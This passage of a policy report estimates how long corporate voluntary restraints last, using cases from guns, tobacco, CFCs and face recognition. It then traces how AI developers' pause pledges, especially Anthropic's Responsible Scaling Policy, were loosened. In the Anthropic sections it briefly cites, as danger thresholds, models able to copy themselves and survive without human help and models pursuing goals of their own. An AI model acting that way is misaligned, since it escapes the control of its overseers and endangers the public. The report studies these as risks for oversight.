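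The conditions also affect each other. If the other gunmakers had signed, angry customers would have had fewer places to go, and the agreement would have cost Smith & Wesson less. Lasting restraint may also produce some of these conditions rather than result from them. Legislators find it easier to ban a product that large companies have already given up, as those companies had with CFC aerosols, and a pact that survives its first years gives people more time to build a monitoring system.

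DuPont's history has the same difficulty. The company refused to stop making CFCs while they had no profitable replacement, foreign rivals were free to keep producing them and nobody had measured the damage. Between September 1986 and March 1988, DuPont started to plan for a market in substitutes, governments agreed to limit its rivals' production and an outside panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned. The company then kept its promise, but these changes came too close together for anyone to tell which were necessary.

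## How long does corporate restraint usually last?

The restraints described so far have lasted from 16 months to 48 years, and some are still in force. A plain average would mislead because nobody knows how long those will last. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method they usually use also works for corporate promises, provided that someone first lists the cases, dates them and decides what counts as an ending.

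### Rifles, cigarettes and execution drugs

In January 1989 a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California. Colt, the largest American maker of military-style rifles, suspended civilian sales of its AR-15 on 15 March until the Bush administration decided whether to ban it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colt Will Halt Sales of AR-15 Assault Rifle*. Colt described those sales as a "multimillion-dollar business". Its rival Sturm Ruger said it would "absolutely not" do the same.

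Colt's restraint lasted 13 months. Investors bought its firearms division in March 1990 and had a modified rifle in some shops by mid-April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debut of Colt’s ‘Sporter’ Revives Assault-Rifle Debate* (1990). The new version had no bayonet mount and came with a five-round magazine, but a Connecticut police chief found that a 30-round magazine still "snapped right in".

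Colt arguably kept its word. It had promised to wait for the administration's decision, and President Bush had by then banned most imports but let American companies keep making and selling such rifles. Restraint can therefore end without a broken promise, so figures for how long it lasts don't show how often companies keep their word. The case is also better evidence than the sale of Smith & Wesson that new owners can end restraint, because the investors themselves decided to bring the rifle back.

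Colt again stopped making rifles for civilians in September 2019. Its chief executive said that the market already had enough sporting rifles and that the company would concentrate on military and police contracts, according to Associated Press' *Gunmaker Colt suspends production of AR-15 for civilian market* (2019). *Colt Now Shipping AR-15s to Consumers again* (2020) reported that gun control advocates welcomed the halt as a victory. Colt resumed in June 2020, once its military and police contracts left room for civilian production and civilian demand had soared. The main count leaves this case out because it was a commercial withdrawal.

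In December 2012, four days after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Dick's Sporting Goods suspended sales of assault-style rifles during "this time of national mourning" and would not say how long the suspension would last, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dick's Sporting Goods suspends rifle sales nationwide*. Eight months later it opened a shop under another name, Field & Stream, where a sales assistant told HuffPost that AR-15s were available. Shops under the Dick's name still sold none. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Dick's ended sales at Field & Stream as well, according to WHYY's *Dick’s Sporting Goods ends sale of assault-style rifles, citing Florida shooting*. Its chief executive, Ed Stack, was still defending that decision when he spoke to Fortune (2019).

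CVS, an American pharmacy chain, gave up more money than any of these. *CVS quits tobacco and shifts focus to health care* (Sheikh, 2014) reported that it took tobacco off the shelves of its roughly 7,700 shops on 3 September 2014. Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco* put the expected loss at about $2 billion a year, which was about 1.4 per cent of CVS's 2014 revenue of $139.4 billion. CVS Health's *Ten years ago, we left tobacco behind* said the company was still the only national pharmacy chain that did not sell tobacco. CVS has thus held out for a decade while its direct rivals sold tobacco, which is more than any gun company managed.

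It is harder to tell how long restraint lasts among makers of execution drugs. In July 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck restricted supplies of pentobarbital, a sedative that many American states used or planned to use in lethal injections. Medical facilities had to sign a statement that they would not use the drug for executions or resell it for them, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In December Lundbeck sold the drug to Akorn, which signed a similar promise.

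Pfizer announced its own controls in May 2016 to keep its drugs from being used in executions. By then, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to this use, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). Pfizer gave up little. *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (The Intercept, 2016) notes that the company had never been known to supply drugs for executions, though it had recently bought a company whose drugs states had used.

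States found other sources. Missouri executed a man with pentobarbital in 2014, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Drug Company Tried to Block the Use of Pentobarbital in Executions*. This limits what the makers' refusal achieved, but doesn't show that they gave it up. In the count, the makers are one case, still intact in May 2016.

### What counts as a case, and what counts as an ending

A promise counts here if a company or group publicly promised to refrain from something it could lawfully do, began to refrain, and left wording and dates clear enough to judge. DuPont's 1975 promise fails this test because it was conditional, and so do all AI pause pledges. IBM's promise is too ambiguous to count. The promises by the distillers and soy traders are borderline, but they are included for now.

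When a business changes hands, its promise still counts as lasting for as long as there is evidence that the new owner keeps it. Events known only by year are dated to the middle of that year.

The end of a promise needs two definitions. Under the wording definition, a promise ends when the company narrows or withdraws it. Under the conduct definition, it ends when the company sells the withheld product or does anything else it had promised not to do. It also ends when the company openly treats the promise as no longer binding, because any restraint after that has little to do with the promise.

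Monsanto's promise on sterile seed ended in 2005 under the wording definition, after nearly six years, when the company began to describe it as a promise about food crops. Under the conduct definition, it had not ended by 2018, when Bayer bought the company and the record stops, because Monsanto had sold no sterile seed. The first Dick's promise ended only under the conduct definition, since the company never withdrew its words but was selling the rifles at another shop within eight months.

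In the table, a plus sign marks a censored case, and the figure is the restraint's length when last confirmed.

| Company and promise | Start | Years, by wording | Years, by conduct | Cause of the end, or why the record stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers: no television advertisements | 1948 | 48 | 48 | Seagram broke the code, then the trade association repealed it |
| S.C. Johnson: no CFCs in aerosols | June 1975 | 3.5+ | 3.5+ | Law made the restraint compulsory |
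| Colt: no civilian AR-15 sales | March 1989 | 1.1 | 1.1 | New owners relaunched a modified rifle |
| Monsanto: no sterile seed | October 1999 | 5.7 | 18.7+ | Narrowed in 2005; Bayer bought the company in 2018 |
| Smith & Wesson: limits on designs and dealers | March 2000 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Narrowed in April 2000; lapsed after the government changed |
| Soy traders: no soy from newly cleared land | 2006 | 19.5 | 19.5 | State tax laws |
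| Drug makers: no pentobarbital for executions | July 2011 | 4.9+ | 4.9+ | Last confirmed in May 2016 |
| Dick's: suspension of assault-style rifles | December 2012 | 5.2+ | 0.7 | Sold at its Field & Stream shop; a wider promise replaced it in 2018 |
| CVS: no tobacco | September 2014 | 10.0+ | 10.0+ | Last confirmed in 2024 |
| Dick's: permanent end to assault-style rifles | February 2018 | 1.7+ | 1.7+ | Last confirmed in October 2019 |
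| Axon: no face recognition on body cameras | 2019 | 6.4 | 6.4 | Trial with Edmonton police |
| Amazon: no face recognition for police | June 2020 | 2.1 | 6.4+ | Narrowed by 2022; still in force in November 2026 |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police | June 2020 | 4.8+ | 4.8+ | Last confirmed in April 2025 |

Several entries are judgement calls. Axon, for example, never formally withdrew its earlier position, but the table lists the Edmonton trial as the end of the wording too.

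### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Six restraints have ended under the conduct definition, and their median length is 3.9 years. This median understates how long restraint usually lasts because it leaves out the unfinished restraints at CVS, Monsanto and Amazon, which have all lasted longer than 3.9 years.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, named after the two American statisticians who published it in 1958, uses the unfinished cases for as long as anyone observed them. It estimates S(t), the share of restraints that survive beyond time t:

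S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over each time, up to t, at which d of the n surviving cases end

Here n is the number of restraints still in force and under observation just before that time. A censored case counts toward n until its record stops, and its removal does not lower the estimate.

Under the conduct definition, all 13 restraints were running when Dick's sold its first rifle at Field & Stream after 0.7 years, so the estimated survival falls to 12/13, or 92 per cent. Colt's restraint ends next, at 1.1 years, when 12 cases are left, and 92 per cent times 11/12 gives 85 per cent. Smith & Wesson's ends at 1.4 years, with 11 cases left, which brings the figure to 77 per cent. The records of four more cases then stop before Axon's restraint ends, so only six cases remain when it does.

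| Conduct: who ended | Years | Surviving cases (n) | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick's (2012) | 0.7 | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| Colt | 1.1 | 12 | 11/12 | 85% |
| Smith & Wesson | 1.4 | 11 | 10/11 | 77% |
| Axon | 6.4 | 6 | 5/6 | 64% |
| Soy traders | 19.5 | 2 | 1/2 | 32% |
| Distillers | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The wording definition gives a different sequence, because Smith & Wesson, Amazon and Monsanto all narrowed their promises before they did anything else.

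| Wording: who ended | Years | Surviving cases (n) | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | 0.1 | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| Colt | 1.1 | 12 | 11/12 | 85% |
| Amazon | 2.1 | 10 | 9/10 | 76% |
| Monsanto | 5.7 | 5 | 4/5 | 61% |
| Axon | 6.4 | 4 | 3/4 | 46% |
| Soy traders | 19.5 | 2 | 1/2 | 23% |
| Distillers | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median duration is the first time at which S(t) falls to 50 per cent or less. All these results were calculated for this report and have not appeared in any published study. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which account only for chance in a small sample.

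| | By wording | By conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after one year | 92% (57 to 99%) | 92% (57 to 99%) |
| Survival after five years | 76% (43 to 92%) | 77% (44 to 92%) |
| Median duration | 6.4 years (at least 2.1) | 19.5 years (at least 1.4) |

The two definitions give similar survival rates at five years, but this is partly a coincidence, because different companies ended their restraint under each. Their medians differ by a factor of three. The 19.5-year median is not very reliable. Only two restraints were still under observation when the soy traders gave up, so that one decision cut the estimated survival rate from 64 to 32 per cent. Without the soy traders and the distillers, there is no median under the conduct definition, because survival never falls to half. The five-year rates barely change, to 72 per cent by wording and 73 per cent by conduct.

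### Why the gun cases matter so much

Under the conduct definition, every restraint that ended within five years concerned guns. Five-year survival is 25 per cent for the four gun promises and 100 per cent for the other nine. The overall figure of 77 per cent therefore describes neither group, and anyone who applies it to a new promise is assuming that the promise resembles a mixture of the two.

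One explanation is that gun owners are unusually well organised, as Smith & Wesson found. Another is that these companies were withholding profitable products that customers could easily buy elsewhere. CVS counts somewhat against the second explanation, since smokers could also buy cigarettes elsewhere, though tobacco made up a tiny part of its sales. Four cases are too few to choose between these explanations.

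The timing of the endings fits the idea that costly restraint fails early. Judged by what the companies did, three restraints ended in the first 17 months and only one in the following 18 years. If costly promises fail quickly and cheap ones hardly ever fail, the remaining promises will look increasingly reliable even though no company has become more committed.

### Which promises get noticed

These cases are not a random sample. Smith & Wesson's agreement is well known because it ended so badly, so anyone looking for broken promises will find it first. Restraint that lasts for decades has more time to attract attention, which makes cases like the distillers and soy traders easier to find. Companies may also have quietly kept or dropped promises that nobody remembers.

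As a rough test, suppose the count missed four promises that companies dropped within a year. Under the conduct definition, seven of 17 restraints would have ended early, and survival at five years would fall from 77 to 59 per cent. If the count instead missed four promises that lasted more than five years, survival would rise to 82 per cent. Borderline cases have a smaller effect. Adding Colt's 2019 halt lowers survival from 77 to 71 per cent, and so does adding IBM instead, if we judge that it broke its promise in 2023.

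The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. Amazon and Microsoft acted in the same week, in response to the same protests, and both were waiting for Congress. A law that satisfied them might have ended both restraints together. Dick's appears twice, and the same management made both decisions. Because of these links, the 13 cases contain less information than 13 unrelated ones would, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

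### What happened to 1,041 emissions targets

A study can avoid missing forgotten promises by starting from a register of promises and checking how each turned out. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) does this for companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using records from CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. It examines only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

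| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the result by 2021. Finnair's target, for example, disappeared: the airline's 2020 financial statements did not mention it, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

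A company that stops mentioning a target has not necessarily missed it, because some companies replace an old target with a more ambitious one. Where the vanished target was a fixed amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the company's published figures, and 63 per cent would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that stopped mentioning their targets, about 72 per cent of the whole sample would have met their targets and 28 per cent would have missed. Most of those that missed would be companies that said nothing.

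The press covered very little of this. The researchers found news coverage of 48 companies that met their targets, three that missed and none whose targets disappeared. Anyone using those reports as a reference class would conclude that companies keep such promises 94 per cent of the time (48 out of 51). For these promises, then, failures are underrepresented in the news, whereas the usual worry is that famous failures are overrepresented.

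Product moratoria probably fall somewhere in between. A journalist can walk into a shop and ask for a rifle, which is how the end of Dick's first promise became public. It is much harder to find out whether a police force has used a cloud service to search for a face. The table is therefore likely to miss more broken or abandoned moratoria among companies that sell to businesses and governments than among shops.

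Jiang and colleagues also found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings when companies missed their targets, although media sentiment and ratings had improved when the companies announced the targets. Three of the failures reached the press. In two of them, shares fell around the time of the news, by about 6 per cent more than expected at Kraft Heinz and 4 per cent more at FedEx. Both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that admitting a broken promise may hurt a company more than breaking it does.

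These results on emissions targets don't transfer directly to moratoria. A company rarely loses customers to a rival by cutting its emissions, and it may save money on fuel, so companies might keep emissions targets more often than costly moratoria. But an emissions target requires a company to change how it operates, so it may be harder to keep than a moratorium on an unfinished product, which may require no action at all.

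### Does joining an industry code help?

The last section gave some evidence that restraint lasts longer when rivals are bound too. Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that American chemical manufacturers set up after the deadly 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, is a larger test of collective promises. In theory, members might improve because they watch and copy one another, or they might benefit from the programme's good name and leave the effort to others.

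King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested both predictions and found that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful association. They concluded that industries struggle to maintain effective self-regulation without explicit penalties. Until 2002 Responsible Care had no outside certification, so a member that did little could easily go unnoticed. Companies had chosen to join, and those with poor records may have had more reason to, so it is harder to tell what effect the programme itself had.

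King went on to report, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that campaign groups or the threat of regulation disciplined members of the better programmes, and that third parties often checked compliance. The soy moratorium had both outside pressure and outside checks. A code that rivals have merely signed is weaker, because a company cannot tell whether the others are obeying it.

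### Technologies that nobody pursued

Two other surveys start from a broader kind of restraint. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. It has investigated three cases: geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Each involved benefits worth billions of dollars a year or more, and decades of restraint.

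But most of those benefits would have gone to the public. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that a vaccine maker, for example, might not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Regulators and ethics boards also did much of the restraining. They risk blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. A company that enforces its own pledge has the opposite incentive, because it keeps the profit from breaking it.

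The researcher Matthijs Maas assembled a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and an early Soviet computer network. He notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember only the weapons that were built. Silence about missed emissions targets creates the opposite bias.

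Both lists help show that restraint is possible, but neither can show how often it happens, because they leave out the technologies that people were tempted by and went on to build. Jiang and colleagues' study would have the same problem if it had counted only the 633 companies that met their targets. Most of Maas's cases also concern governments, which don't have to answer to shareholders. Maas doesn't claim that his cases make restraint in AI likely. He argues that past unilateral restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to build and earn nothing along the way, and AI fits that description poorly.

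### AI companies' limits on military use

AI companies have already made promises to restrict military use of their technology, which resemble product moratoria. Their record of keeping these promises is mixed. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024. A group of robot makers pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

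Anthropic set two narrower limits, barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and for autonomous lethal activities. On 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of that week to relax them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. As with Mato Grosso's tax law, a government was pressing a company to give up its restraint, but here the government was also the customer. Amazon and Microsoft faced no such ultimatum over their refusal to serve police forces.

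The case table leaves out all four promises because it includes only cases with confirmed dates. Google's is the easiest to add roughly. Judged by its wording, it lasted about seven years, and adding it would raise the median under that definition only slightly, from 6.4 to 7 years. Google's conduct is harder to classify because the company may have withdrawn the promise long before it sold anything the promise had ruled out.

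## What have AI developers promised about pausing, and how have the promises changed?

AI pause pledges are all conditional, so none could be counted among the past restraints. But developers have revised these pledges often enough since 2018 to show which promises they were willing to keep making. The terms to compare are what triggers a pause, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what the company must then stop, and what allows it to continue.

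### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI published a charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety. It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

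OpenAI would have had to judge its rival's chances of success and its values, and it left the other details to case-by-case agreements. A company that did not want to stop could easily have found the other project too careless to deserve help. Still, OpenAI used the clause to reassure people. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

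In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that they no longer mentioned stepping aside, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also described a change of focus since the charter. OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the charter, which was still on its website in June. The company has treated the promise much as Finnair treated its emissions target, which the airline simply stopped mentioning.

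### Anthropic's pledge of September 2023

Anthropic tied its promise to the danger of its own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of new models whenever it could not provide the safety measures they required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally".

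The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its 2023 models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to have experts try and fail to get dangerous help from it.

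Nobody can test a model continuously during training, so a model may become dangerous before its developer notices. Anthropic therefore promised to test every three months and whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. For example, a model might pass a test at 100 units of effective compute and cross the warning line at 101. The next test would come at 400 units and the danger would begin at about 606, so the company would still have time to stop.

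If a model triggered a warning in testing before the protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise, it had to define the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place before resuming. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

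Anthropic judged the results of its own tests, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic could also loosen the policy substantially in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not justify this. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", since that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom.

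### Similar promises from other developers

Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after allowing for safeguards. The company said it would not release a model rated above medium and would stop developing one rated above high. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was less definite in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause release or development or take other precautions.

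In the Seoul commitments of the same month, 16 companies made this kind of promise together, but each set its own thresholds. Meta, one of the signatories, promised in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk, and not to release one that posed a high risk until it had reduced the risk.

In every row of the table, the company itself decides whether the trigger has occurred.

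| Promise | Trigger | What must stop | What lets the company continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Competing with that rival | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests give a warning before protections are ready | Training and release | Protections in place, a test that proves too cautious, or an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Risk remains high or critical despite safeguards | Release if high; development too if critical | Safeguards that reduce the risk |
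| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model reaches a warning level before protections are ready | Release or development, unless other precautions are enough | Protections in place |
| Seoul signatories, May 2024 | The company cannot keep risk below its own threshold | Development and release | Risk back below the threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Risk is high or critical | Release if high; development too if critical | Safeguards that reduce the risk |

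### Exceptions for careless rivals

None of the promises in the table had an ordinary competitor clause when the company first made it. By the spring of 2025, three of these developers had added something similar. In February, Google DeepMind warned that its adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. In April, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

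Anthropic had its own clause by May 2025. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still promised to "pause training" if a new model was at least as capable as one whose security requirements it could not yet meet. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger "would be small" in that case. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected very similar reasoning twenty months earlier.

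OpenAI's promises changed even more. In 2018 it said it would stop if a careful rival took the lead. By 2025 it said it could relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival's product. The two clauses don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces.

Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the risk to be minimal, extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which it said the science could not yet support. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. In May, the month it first switched on its level 3 protections, it dropped the requirement that they stop theft by sophisticated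 insiders.

Each of these changes had a plausible technical reason, and Anthropic also added new thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. But several of the changes relaxed a requirement soon after Anthropic had found it hard to meet, or shortly before the requirement would have applied.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic could not train models beyond a dangerous threshold until it had the required safeguards, unless it used the competitor clause. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

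Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

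Anthropic kept some duties to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, and even then, whether it must delay depends on its rivals. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, defines a highly capable model as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, roughly a doubling of the pace.

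| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good |
| at least one such rival has weak protections | No |

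The last row is not in Anthropic's text but follows from the other two. It also describes the most likely situation, if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Even when a duty might apply, Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, so it is generally free to continue when in doubt.

The rewrite also changed the conditions for a pause. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training if a model could help people make biological weapons and the company's security was inadequate. Anthropic still promises to maintain protections against that misuse, but it no longer promises to stop training if they fall short. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and a revision in April made clear that it was free to do so, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

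Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly to change procedures. The July revision affects the remaining trigger. Anthropic explained that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year and still does, but would now grow only threefold without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not count this, since the overall pace is no faster than before. It wants the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration and concedes that this has been hard to define.

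### Why Anthropic said a lone pause could backfire

One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with volunteers took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

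Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models reached the higher levels, but they had done little. Some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to provide alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

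Its main argument was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful one stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to *TIME*, saying he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor quoted these words without naming him.

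This argument works only if a pause would have little effect on rivals. If Anthropic's new models spur other developers to move faster, a pause might slow them down, and if a pause alarmed governments, it might bring regulation closer. Anthropic may be right that neither effect would be large enough, but it didn't estimate either. It could have made the same argument in September 2023, but it made the promise anyway. Its hope of help from governments had changed since then.

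Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it had been forced to pause. But a test of the pledge may have been getting closer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have required a pause. Anthropic already had the required security, but it would also have had to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold would have required protection against theft by states.

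### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon" and so made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. But he thought the company was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its promises. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

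Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, thought specific commitments had been a mistake from the start. He had not been at the company when it made them. Anthropic could also point out that it had always called the policy a living document and had reserved the right to amend it. Mowshowitz replied that presenting this change as a natural extension of that approach was misleading. The first version of the policy partly supports him, since Anthropic wrote in it that it expected most updates to be incremental. Mowshowitz also thought the old competitor clause read like a provision for emergencies, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

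Anthropic probably stayed within the terms of its policy but still failed to do what readers could reasonably have expected. A reader in 2023 could have found the amendment procedure, but would also have found a footnote rejecting the excuse the company later adopted. How much anyone lost by relying on the pledge is harder to establish. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and that the policy helped inform laws in California and New York. But those laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, so they still have an effect without Anthropic's promise to pause.

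GovAI, the research centre that studied coordinated pausing, also had mixed views on the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The original promise stood for 889 days (about 29 months). If the competitor clause counts as its end, it lasted at most 603 days (about 20 months), because the clause was in force by 14 May 2025. Neither figure can be compared with the lengths of past moratoria, because Anthropic was not withholding anything under the pledge during that time.

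### What became of the promises to the White House

An older set of AI promises gives some idea how companies behave after signing. The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations, but did not include a pause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments.

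The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

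Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The average score on that commitment was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, which is too high to fit the individual scores it describes.) By contrast, 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. As with Monsanto's pledge, keeping such easy promises is weak evidence that a company would keep a pledge to pause.

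The average is not the share of promises that companies kept. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a zero may mean only that the evidence was private. The scores could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them and require companies to report what they have done.

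### Offers to slow down together

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was openly saying it would slow down if other developers did. It had argued in June that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind. In its July policy, it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry was probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof was good enough. National regulators could do this, or, in the short run, independent auditors.

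In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common capability thresholds for AI developers. Common thresholds would correct a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own. Each developer would know that its rivals were supposed to stop at the same point. Developers would still need to agree on who ran the tests and how to interpret the results. Anthropic found the results ambiguous even for its own models, and competitors would have more reason to disagree.

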